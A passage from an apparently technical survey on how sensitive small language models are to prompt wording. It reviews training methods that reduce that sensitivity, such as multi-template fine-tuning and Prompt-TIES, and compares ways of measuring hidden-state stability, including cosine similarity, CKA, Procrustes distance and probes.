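| Random 30% of questions in four formats | 1.9 | 90.4 | 17.0 | 89.0 | 13.0 |
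| All questions in four formats | 4.0 | 92.2 | 19.6 | 90.1 | 13.4 |

The second row is the important control because it has as much training data as the 30% mixture, so the difference between their results must come from the formats. Extra multiple-choice training raised GLM4-9B's multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%, slightly more than training on all four formats did, but it lowered accuracy on fill-in-the-blank sentences from 24.8% to 22.6%. The multiple-choice data already contained three paraphrases of each question, so varying the wording within one format didn't teach the model to answer in another.

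Liu and colleagues measure consistency by dividing the "all four" figure by the "at least one" figure. For GLM4-9B, this ratio rose from 15.8% to 21.3%. The denominator is inflated because a model can get half of the true-or-false statements right by guessing, and each of those questions then counts as solved in at least one format. The formats also differ greatly in difficulty, and the "all four" figure can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest one, the sentences with a gap. It is more informative to consider only the questions that GLM4-9B solved in the gap format. Before training, it solved 49% of these in all four formats, compared with 60% after training on all formats and 53% in the multiple-choice control. By this measure, training on several formats made the model more consistent, but much of the rise in the "all four" figure came from better answers to the hardest format.

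Rewriting 10% of the questions gave GLM4-9B more than half of the gain in the "all four" column, with a training set only 1.3 times the basic size. Liu and colleagues also tried selecting for rewriting the questions on which the untrained model was least consistent. That helped GLM4-9B a little, but with 30% of the questions, random selection worked better for Llama 3.1 8B.

Training narrowed the gap to larger models but did not always close it. After full training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 13.4% of questions in all four formats, close to the 15.3% solved by the untrained 70-billion-parameter version. GLM4-9B solved 19.6%, compared with 26.0% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter version of GLM4.

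All these tests use new questions in the four formats the models were trained on, so they don't show how the models would handle a fifth format. The closest test of that is BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks with its own prompts. GLM4-9B's accuracy there rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the kind of task. The multiple-choice control did slightly better on two of the three kinds and worse on open questions. BIG-Bench Hard can measure accuracy on unfamiliar prompts but not consistency, because it doesn't ask the same question in different ways.

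Producing the training data takes the most effort. Four large models screened, rewrote and reviewed the questions. Human annotators still judged that only about 92% of a sample preserved the intended answer, so some training examples probably have the wrong answer.

### Training on many templates

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) tests the harder case where both the template and the task are new. Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets for tasks such as question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis, then tested them on 11 datasets for other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Every dataset had several human-written templates, with between 5 and 15 for each test dataset.

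Sadrieh fully fine-tuned the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and used LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. LoRA takes fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Some runs used each training example in one template, and others used it in all the templates that called for the same answer, about five on average.

The main score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. It runs from 0 to 1. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the scores for one test example under $k$ templates and $\bar s$ is their mean, the example's variance is

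$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_l - \bar s)^2.$$

If every score is either 0 or 1 and the model gets an example right under a fraction $p$ of the templates, the variance of that example's scores is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 when the model is right under nine templates out of ten and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at five out of ten. Sadrieh leaves out examples that score below 0.375 under every template, because a model that always fails would otherwise look stable.

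The table shows average scores multiplied by 100. The figures for one template are means over three runs, each with a different template. "Worst" is the lowest template score in each test dataset, averaged across the datasets.

| Model | Average: one template | Average: many | Worst: one template | Worst: many | Variance: one template | Variance: many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 54.8 | 37.4 | 44.1 | 0.136 | 0.124 |
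| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.2 | 52.2 | 27.8 | 30.9 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 65.8 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 59.9 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

Training on many templates raised the average score and the worst-template score of all four models, even though the test templates and tasks were new. It had much less effect on the variance. The two small models' individual answers still changed often, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 62.3 with the best template for each dataset, twice its score with the worst.

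The comparison isn't quite even, because a run with five templates per example also has about five times as many training steps. Sadrieh reports that longer training didn't help in early tests. The control in Liu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that variety matters more than the amount of training.

Sadrieh also tested new examples from the training datasets, using the templates from the many-template runs. Training on many templates had a larger advantage over training on one here than on the new tasks. The single-template models had been trained on these tasks, but not with most of these templates. Part of the gain from training on many templates therefore comes from having seen the specific templates, and only the rest carries over to unfamiliar ones.

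Training on several templates was safer than trying to pick one good one, though each added template brought a smaller gain than the last. The choice of a single template did affect scores. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.5 when trained on each dataset's first template and 50.1 when trained on the third. But when Sadrieh looked for the best single template for each dataset, it was the same for both small models on only about 30% of the datasets, and training on the apparent best ones didn't reliably help.

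Templates are hard to rank because the best one differs from example to example. Sadrieh measures this by comparing the accuracy gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset with the average gap for individual examples:

$$\text{interaction} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap for the dataset}}{\text{average gap for an example}}.$$

In the invented ten-question table used earlier to explain measures of sensitivity, the best and worst templates differ by 10 points, but five questions have a gap of 1 and the other five have a gap of 0. The average gap per question is therefore 50 points, and the interaction is 80%. The interaction averaged 54% across Sadrieh's models.

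All the models in this comparison had been fine-tuned. A direct test of fine-tuning against few-shot prompting would also need to include the same models without fine-tuning, with solved examples in their prompts.

### When templates pull the weights in different directions

Ordinary training averages the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the loss, over the examples in a batch. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each template on the same examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and the average gradient was about a fifth smaller than the individual ones.

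The 57% is less conflict than random directions would produce. If each of the five templates pushed each weight in a random direction, all five would agree on about 1 in 16 weights and disagree on the other 94%. The gradients of different templates were fairly similar overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

To resolve the disagreements, Sadrieh adapted TIES, a method for combining separately trained models. The adapted method, Prompt-TIES, first sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining values, takes the sign of the sum and averages only the values with that sign. If three templates give a weight the values 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, ordinary averaging yields 0.2, while Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and yields 0.45.

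Compared with ordinary training on many templates, this roughly halved the variance in the two fully fine-tuned models, from 0.114 to 0.067 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.124 to 0.056 in Qwen3-0.6B. The average score fell by 2.2 points in Llama and 0.7 in Qwen, and the worst-template scores hardly changed. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the variance changed little, falling from 0.031 to 0.026 in Llama and rising from 0.033 to 0.034 in Qwen. Sadrieh attributes the small change to LoRA, but both larger models were trained with LoRA and neither smaller one was, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of model size.

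The improvement also depends on how the answers are scored. With log-probability scoring, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 in Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh argues that capable models score close to the maximum under this method, which leaves little room for differences. That can't explain the small reductions in these two models, whose average accuracy was between 46% and 50% under every training method. Sadrieh also makes a better argument, that a deployed model has to write its answer without a list of options.

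ROUGE-L gives partial credit for shared words, which is a weakness here. If the right answer is "The dog was hungry" and a model writes "The dog was tired" under every template, it scores 0.75 each time, and the example counts as solvable and perfectly stable. Sadrieh inspected six examples from COPA, a test of cause and effect, on which ordinary training had given very unstable answers. With Prompt-TIES, Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer under all templates on four of them, but it was consistently wrong on at least one. Lower variance is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

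Prompt-TIES stores a separate gradient in memory for each template. At 16 bits per value, a gradient for a model with 1 billion parameters takes 2 gigabytes, so ten templates take 20 gigabytes. Sadrieh split the gradients across graphics cards where more than one was available. A training run on many templates took six to ten hours, using one data-centre card for the small models and four for the larger ones.

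### Forcing outputs or hidden states to agree

Besides varying the training data, a developer can add a penalty for disagreement between wordings to the loss. Sadrieh tested two earlier methods that do this, PPCL and CoIN. PPCL penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities under different wordings. CoIN pulls together the hidden states for two wordings of the same example and pushes apart those for different examples.

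PPCL was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B, with a variance of 0.022 and a worst-template score of 56.3. For both Qwen models, however, its average score was lower than with training on the first template alone. Its penalty made the Llama models' output probabilities more similar across the training templates, but this effect disappeared on new tasks. Sadrieh chose the penalty's weight using only Llama 3.2 1B, which may have disadvantaged the Qwen models.

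CoIN was steadier than ordinary training on many templates, but rarely better. Its objective compares hidden states at the last token of the correct answer, which the model receives during training. The examples it pushes apart have different answers, so a model can satisfy the objective by storing the answer it has just read, without recognising that two wordings of a prompt mean the same thing.

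Sadrieh therefore moved the objective to the last token of the prompt, before the answer appears. At that token, the hidden states for different wordings of the same example became more alike, relative to those for different examples. The gap in average similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.61 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 in Qwen3-0.6B. But this didn't make the two models' answers more stable. The variance didn't improve, and the average score fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen. The test covers one objective with one set of weights, so other ways of aligning hidden states may work better. Sadrieh describes but doesn't test a 2025 method that trains only the layers whose hidden states differ most between wordings.

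### Reducing sensitivity without training

Some methods change how the model is used but not its weights. One of them, calibration, corrects a preference for certain answers that the prompt itself creates. It replaces the review with a neutral text such as "N/A" and records the model's probabilities, which might be 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". If a real review then gets 0.6 and 0.4, dividing by the neutral values gives about 0.86 and 1.33, so the corrected answer is "negative". This removes a bias that applies equally to every input. It can't help when a template works for one review but leads to a wrong answer on another, which is the more common pattern in Sadrieh's results.

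Prompt search tries many wordings and keeps the one that scores best on a set of test cases. It helps a developer who controls the final prompt, but the developer has to repeat the search for each new task, and the result may not suit another model. It also doesn't help a user who types a question in their own words.

A third approach is to ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. This needs no labelled data and can reduce the differences between templates on each example, but it doesn't necessarily raise accuracy, as Faghih and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. Voting over five wordings also takes about five times as much computation for every answer, which matters on a phone. Training on five templates takes more computation at the start, but afterwards the model answers each question only once.

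## How to measure whether hidden states stay the same

Sadrieh made the hidden states for different wordings much more alike without making the answers more stable. This can happen because hidden states can be alike in ways that have little to do with the answer. Distances and similarity scores measure how far the states move or how much their arrangement changes. Probes test whether a particular piece of information, such as a review's sentiment, is still readable and still in the same place. To find out whether a change in the hidden states affects the answer, a researcher has to intervene in the model.

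### Two matrices from the same inputs

Researchers usually run $n$ inputs, such as film reviews, through the model under templates $A$ and $B$. They save one hidden state, a vector of $d$ numbers, from each run. The states under template $A$ form the rows of a matrix $H_A$, and those under template $B$ form the rows of $H_B$. Row $i$ of both matrices comes from the same input, so $\mathbf{h}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{h}_i^B$ differ only because of the template.

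The researcher first has to choose a layer, and a result from one layer can't be assumed to hold for the whole model. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* compares hidden states for the same inputs under two prompts at every layer of six models, three of which also process images. The relative squared distance between the two sets of states was 0.0001 to 0.01 in early layers and rose almost steadily to between 0.1 and 1 by the final layer. Those prompts asked different questions, so rewording alone may cause smaller changes.

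The researcher also has to choose which token's hidden state to compare. The natural choice is the last token, because its state can reflect the whole prompt. Both templates should end with the same token, such as a colon, or the comparison will partly measure the difference between the final tokens. The states at the review's own tokens can be misleading, because changes to the text after the review don't affect them.

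Averaging over all tokens, as Raja and Vats did, mixes in the template's own words. Suppose a template adds 5 tokens to a 20-token review. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the average state of the review's tokens and $\mathbf{t}$ that of the template's, the overall average is

$$0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.2\,\mathbf{t}.$$

If a new template has the same length and leaves $\mathbf{r}$ unchanged, the average still moves by a fifth of the change in $\mathbf{t}$. For a 95-token review, it moves by only a twentieth. The same template change therefore seems to affect short reviews more than long ones.

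Extreme values make this worse. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them mainly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. If the first token has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is about 320 over 25 tokens and 267 over 30. Adding five tokens to the template therefore lowers the average by about 53, even if none of the original tokens' states change.

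### Displacement and cosine similarity

The simplest measure is the Euclidean displacement $\lVert \mathbf{h}_i^B - \mathbf{h}_i^A \rVert$, the straight-line distance between a review's two states. It has no natural scale, because hidden states are much longer vectors in some models and layers than in others. Dividing by the typical distance between different reviews under one template gives a number that is easier to interpret:

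$$\frac{\text{mean of } \lVert \mathbf{h}_i^B - \mathbf{h}_i^A \rVert}{\text{mean of } \lVert \mathbf{h}_i^A - \mathbf{h}_j^A \rVert \text{ over pairs } i \neq j}.$$

A value of 0.1 means that changing the template moves a review's state a tenth as far as replacing the review with another one. The value doesn't show the direction of the movement, which matters because a short move across a decision boundary changes the answer, even if a much longer move in a direction that later layers don't use is harmless.

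An average can also hide a few inputs that are much more sensitive than the rest. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranks individual inputs by how much a model stretches or compresses their distances to neighbouring inputs between its first and last layers. This score doesn't compare templates, but it could help a researcher choose inputs to examine more closely.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

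$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so if a template doubles every hidden state, the cosine stays at 1, even though doubling can change the output of a probe with a fixed threshold.

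One large coordinate can also determine the whole result. The vectors $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$ have a cosine of

$$\frac{100 \times 100 - 1 \times 1}{100^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9999}{10001} \approx 0.9998,$$

although their second coordinates are opposite. If the second coordinate carries the sentiment, the cosine is nearly perfect for a favourable and an unfavourable review. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) gives the general argument: as one shared coordinate grows, the cosine of two vectors approaches 1 whatever their other coordinates are.

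Real language models come close to this example. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the cosine between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, the average was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of it. Those three also largely determined which pairs looked similar. Without them, the cosines from the other 765 coordinates explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones. The paper reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which is a problem when comparing templates that differ in punctuation.

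The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the first coordinate has a mean of 100 across all reviews and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two vectors above then become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with a cosine of −1. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, standardising brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in GPT-2's last layer, where the dominant coordinates also varied much more than the others.

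Removing the large coordinates is riskier. It barely changed GPT-2's predictions, but Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found larger effects in most of eight newer models. Setting 12 extreme coordinates in the last layer of Llama 3 8B to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%, while doing the same to 12 random coordinates had almost no effect. In most of the models, the extreme coordinates raise the probability of common words such as "the". Gemma 9B lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, so their importance has to be tested for each model.

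### Comparing the arrangement of all inputs

CKA compares the overall arrangement of the reviews. The software subtracts each column's mean from $H_A$ and $H_B$ and computes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H_B^\top H_A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_A^\top H_A \rVert_F\,\lVert H_B^\top H_B \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to making a table of dot products between all pairs of reviews under each template and then taking the cosine between the two tables. If the same reviews are close together under both templates, CKA is high.

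*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. CKA was designed to give the same score when all states are rotated together or scaled by a common factor. This makes sense for two separately trained networks, because the seventh coordinate of one has no particular relation to the seventh coordinate of the other. Two templates, however, run through the same model, whose later layers apply the same weights to the same coordinates. Rotating all of one template's states can therefore change the model's answers without changing the CKA score. So can shifting them all by a constant, which has no effect on CKA because the software subtracts the mean.

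CKA also needs many inputs. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard version approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs, even for unrelated matrices. For two matrices of independent random numbers, its value is about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 100 reviews, the expected CKA between two unrelated sets of random numbers is 0.88. With 10,000 reviews, it falls to 0.07. Hidden states usually vary in fewer directions than random numbers do, which reduces this bias, but a CKA of 0.9 from 100 prompts is still weak evidence of stability. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most variants of CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images in vision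 models.

Procrustes distance asks how much difference remains after the best possible rotation or reflection. After subtracting the column means, a scaled version is

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \frac{\lVert H_A Q - H_B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_B \rVert_F^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that the two arrangements have the same shape and size. The measure is easier to interpret than CKA because it is an ordinary distance after alignment, but, like CKA, it misses shifts and rotations. The alignment can also overfit, because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters. The researcher should therefore fit it on some reviews and calculate the distance on others. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* uses five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different fifth of the inputs each time.

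Neither measure reliably predicts behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes tests in which Procrustes distance generally tracked changes in behaviour more closely than CKA. But *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) also tested image networks that differed only in their random starting point. Across 16 kinds of image corruption, the rank correlation with behaviour ranged from −0.225 to 0.171 for Procrustes distance and from −0.145 to 0.161 for CKA. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports that linear CKA predicted accuracy less well than two other measures after researchers replaced a layer's weights. No comparable test exists for small language models under different templates.

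### Separability and probe transfer

A probe looks for one piece of information instead of comparing whole states. To measure separability under template $B$, the researcher trains a new probe on some of the states in $H_B$ and tests it on others. The result is often given as an AUC. If the probe gives favourable reviews the scores $s_i$ and unfavourable ones the scores $u_j$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs with } s_i > u_j \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{pairs with } s_i = u_j}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

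Suppose three favourable reviews score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unfavourable ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The favourable review scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need a threshold.

A high AUC doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe was trained to find, and the probe may have learned something else. Li and Subramani tested for this second problem in 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its grammatical form, such as past tense. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe after giving each word a random label. For dictionary forms, accuracy in early layers was 80% to 100%, but the probes did almost as well with random labels, so they had mostly memorised words. For grammatical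 forms, accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points higher with the real labels than with random ones.

A probe can also memorise reviews when the same review appears under several templates. If it is trained on a review under template $A$ and tested on the same review under template $B$, it may detect the film instead of the sentiment. All versions of a review therefore have to go in the same set, either training or test.

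An untrained model is another useful baseline. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) used linear probes to find the words in a sentence that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" Their largest model had 80 million parameters, slightly fewer than the small models considered so far. The probe's word-overlap score was 44.7 with the pre-trained model and 26.1 with an untrained model of the same design, so less than half of the score can be credited to pre-training. (In both cases, the model's input vectors were trained along with the probe.) They also used CKA to compare the model's states before and after fine-tuning. The CKA similarity dropped to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deepest layers, but they needed the probes to find out how much of the information was there before fine-tuning.

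To measure probe transfer, the researcher takes a probe trained under template $A$, with weights $\mathbf{w}_A$ and offset $b_A$, and applies it unchanged under template $B$:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbf{w}_A \cdot \mathbf{h}_i^B + b_A.$$

If the probe still works, the information is still encoded in a way the probe can read. If it fails, the information may have moved or disappeared, and only a new probe can show which. The probe can also fail because of an arbitrary choice during training. Many different probes may separate the reviews equally well under template $A$, but some will transfer better than others, so the researcher should repeat the test with probes trained on different samples.

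### Four changes to the same states

This example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose a model has two coordinates. The first is 10 for long reviews and −10 for short ones, and the second is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. Under template $A$, the states of four reviews are $(10, 1)$, $(-10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$ and $(-10, -1)$, and the average distance between them is about 14. A probe trained under template $A$ classifies a review as favourable if the second coordinate is above 0. The table shows what happens if template $B$ changes all four states in the same way.

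| Change under template $B$ | Average displacement | Average cosine | CKA | Procrustes distance | New probe: AUC | Old probe: AUC | Old probe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 to the first coordinate | 20 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Subtract 3 from the second | 3 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 14.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Set the second to 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

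The largest displacement doesn't impair the probe, because it doesn't change the sentiment coordinate. The smallest displacement removes the sentiment completely, yet cosine, CKA and Procrustes distance all show almost no change. Length accounts for 99% of the variation in these states, so any measure of their overall arrangement mostly reflects length.

In the second row, the constant shift puts every review below the old probe's threshold, but the AUC remains 1 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. A researcher who reports only the AUC of a transferred probe will miss this failure. Rotation is more damaging because the old probe then measures length instead of sentiment, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

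*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* found that constant shifts, which CKA can't detect, explain the largest share of the change between prompts. Applying only the shift at one layer moved the models' answers towards those for the other prompt.

Testing the old probe and a new one together distinguishes these cases:

| | A new probe works under template $B$ | A new probe fails under template $B$ |
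|---|---|---|
| The old probe works | The information is still in place | The new probe probably had too little training data |
| The old probe fails | The information is still there but has moved | That kind of probe can no longer read the information |

The bottom-right result doesn't prove that the information is gone. A non-linear probe might still find it, or it might be in another token's state. Real results are rarely as clear as the example. If a new probe has an accuracy of 90% and the old one 75%, the information has moved enough to make the old probe misclassify some reviews, but not most.

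### When CKA falls and the probe still works

CKA can also report a large change where a probe finds none. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the states move together in one direction and the rest stay where they are. As the moving group gets further away, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of the states that stay}\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all states}}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

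where $\rho$ is the share of states that stay and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the original states vary. The states are centred before the move.

In one test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from each of two cubes with 1,000 dimensions, sides of length 1 and centres 1.1 apart. They then moved one cube away from the other. Half of the points stayed, so the first factor is 1. The centre of the fixed cube is 0.55 from the overall mean, which gives 0.3025 when squared. The mean squared length is about 83.6 and $D$ is about 987, so the limit is

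$$\frac{0.3025}{83.6}\times\sqrt{987} \approx 0.11.$$

The measured CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, even though the points within each cube hadn't moved relative to one another and the two cubes were still separate.

They found the same in a network that classifies small photographs. They moved the states of one class in a direction that didn't cross any class boundary. CKA fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier assigned more than 90% of the states to the right class both before and after the move, so the information had stayed in place in the sense used in the table above.

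Changing the prompt could have a similar effect. If a clearer question makes the model separate favourable and unfavourable reviews more sharply, the two groups of hidden states move apart and CKA may fall, even though the model has improved. Low CKA between templates therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a problem.

A single outlier can lower the CKA score. If only one of 10,000 states moves, the first factor in the formula is about 0.0001, and CKA approaches a value close to 0 as the distance grows. Davari and colleagues confirmed this with their photographs, though they had to move the state a long way. Extreme values in language models might produce such outliers, for instance when one prompt ends with an unusual token.

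High CKA can be just as misleading. Davari and colleagues retrained networks to produce chosen CKA values while keeping their outputs the same. They made all layers of one network look highly similar, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA arbitrarily close to 0 because one contains many copies of some features.

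These results come from mathematics and image networks, and Davari and colleagues stress that not all of the problematic changes occur in practice. They recommend using CKA with other measures. For small language models, the middle layers require particular care. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounted for over 90% of the variation in some middle layers. CKA mostly compares those directions in such layers and gives little information about the rest.

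### A protocol for comparing templates

The following procedure combines the measures for the film-review task. It works equally well for other tasks with known labels.

1. Choose reviews that the model classifies well above the level of guessing under a reference template. Split them into three groups, for training probes, for choosing settings and for the final test, and keep all versions of a review in the same group. Set aside some templates for the final test too, because settings that suit the first few templates may not suit new ones.

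2. Save the last token's hidden state at every layer under every template. Standardise the coordinates with means and standard deviations from the reference template. Standardising each template separately would subtract its own mean and so remove the constant shift.

3. Measure how far each rewording moves a review's state, and divide by the average distance between unrelated reviews under the reference template. Report the results with and without standardisation, since a few large coordinates may matter to the model. If the analysis also includes CKA, use the corrected version and say how many reviews it is based on.

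4. Add a control that changes the meaning but hardly changes the text, such as replacing "beautifully directed" with "badly directed" in the same template. Suppose a rewording moves the state by 0.3 times the distance between unrelated reviews. That looks modest, but if reversing the sentiment moves it by only 0.1, the rewording has three times the effect of a change in meaning. The control also tests the probe, which should change its answer when the sentiment changes.

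5. Train a sentiment probe under the reference template and test it on new reviews under the other templates, then train new probes under those templates for comparison. Report both accuracy and AUC. Repeat the test in the opposite direction, because a probe trained under another template may rely on a coordinate that is only informative there. Repeat everything with random labels and with several random selections of training reviews.

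6. Report the results for every layer. With 35 layers, at least one will probably look unusually stable or unstable by chance. If a single layer has to represent the model, choose it with the second group of reviews, before looking at the final test.

7. Find reviews that the model gets right under the reference template and wrong under another. Run the model under the second template, replace the last token's state at one layer with the state from the reference template, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If the model now gives the correct answer, the difference between the two states at that layer was enough to cause the error.

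The last step needs its own controls. Inserting the state of another review with the opposite sentiment should produce the opposite answer, while adding a random vector of the same length as the measured change should have little effect. The researcher also has to judge the result by the model's answer. Li and Subramani, for instance, added vectors to hidden states to turn a past tense into an "-ing" form, but used their probe to decide whether this had worked. They found that such changes were less effective in layers where a few directions dominated, even though probes could still detect the grammatical form there. This result shows how the probe responds to the changes, and the model may respond differently.

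A successful replacement is weaker evidence in late layers than in early ones. At the top layer, the model computes the next token from the last token's state alone, so inserting the reference state necessarily restores the reference template's next token. In earlier layers, the last token can still draw on other tokens' states, which come from the second template. If a replacement fails there, the change may still matter, because the cause may be spread over several tokens. The researcher can test this by replacing the states of several tokens at once, if those tokens occur in both templates.

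## What happens to facts and tasks inside the model when the wording changes

The hidden states of small models seem fairly stable when an instruction is reworded. They change much more when the text contains errors or is in another language, or when an instruction replaces solved examples. The evidence comes from probes that distinguish true statements from false ones and from vectors that make a model perform a task. The most surprising claim, that facts are most fragile in the largest model, probably results largely from how the researchers measured fragility.

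### True and false statements after a change of form

Haller and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, seven of them small. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order, negation and translation, and measured how well the models' internal states still separated true statements from false ones. The True-False dataset contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For MMLU, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA, they made statements by joining each question to one of its possible answers.

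They used three methods. A linear probe and a non-linear one (a small neural network) read the hidden state of the statement's last token. The third method, P(True), uses the model's output. It shows the model six solved examples, asks whether a new statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and computes

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

from the probabilities of the two letters. The researchers trained new probes on each altered version of a dataset, so the results measure separability and not probe transfer.

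For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. The AUC fell as alterations raised the text's perplexity, a proxy for unfamiliarity. On the other three datasets, the non-linear probe's AUC started at 0.75 or higher and also fell as perplexity rose.

Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis with only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The AUC was higher throughout, but its decline was no gentler. For the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for all questions. A correct answer to a benchmark question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's internal states will still represent the fact as true after a few typos.

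Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is brittle, but the model may instead have trouble reading the altered text. If a typo turns "Lisbon" into "Lsibon", the model may fail to identify the city, and it then can't retrieve the country even if it has stored the fact. A second probe, trained to identify the city, would help distinguish the two explanations. If it failed on the same statements, the problem would lie in reading the name.

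### Why the largest model looks the most fragile

The table shows the slopes on True-False, where a more negative number means the AUC fell faster as perplexity rose. All models except the OLMo base model are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
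| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B base | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |

With the non-linear probe, Gemma 3 4B has the flattest slope and Llama 3.1 70B the steepest. Haller and colleagues therefore suggest that scale may make representations less robust. But the two 7B OLMo models have slopes almost as steep as the 70B model's, and OLMo 2's slope hardly changes between 7B and 13B. With P(True), the 70B model has the flattest slope of the three larger Llama models.

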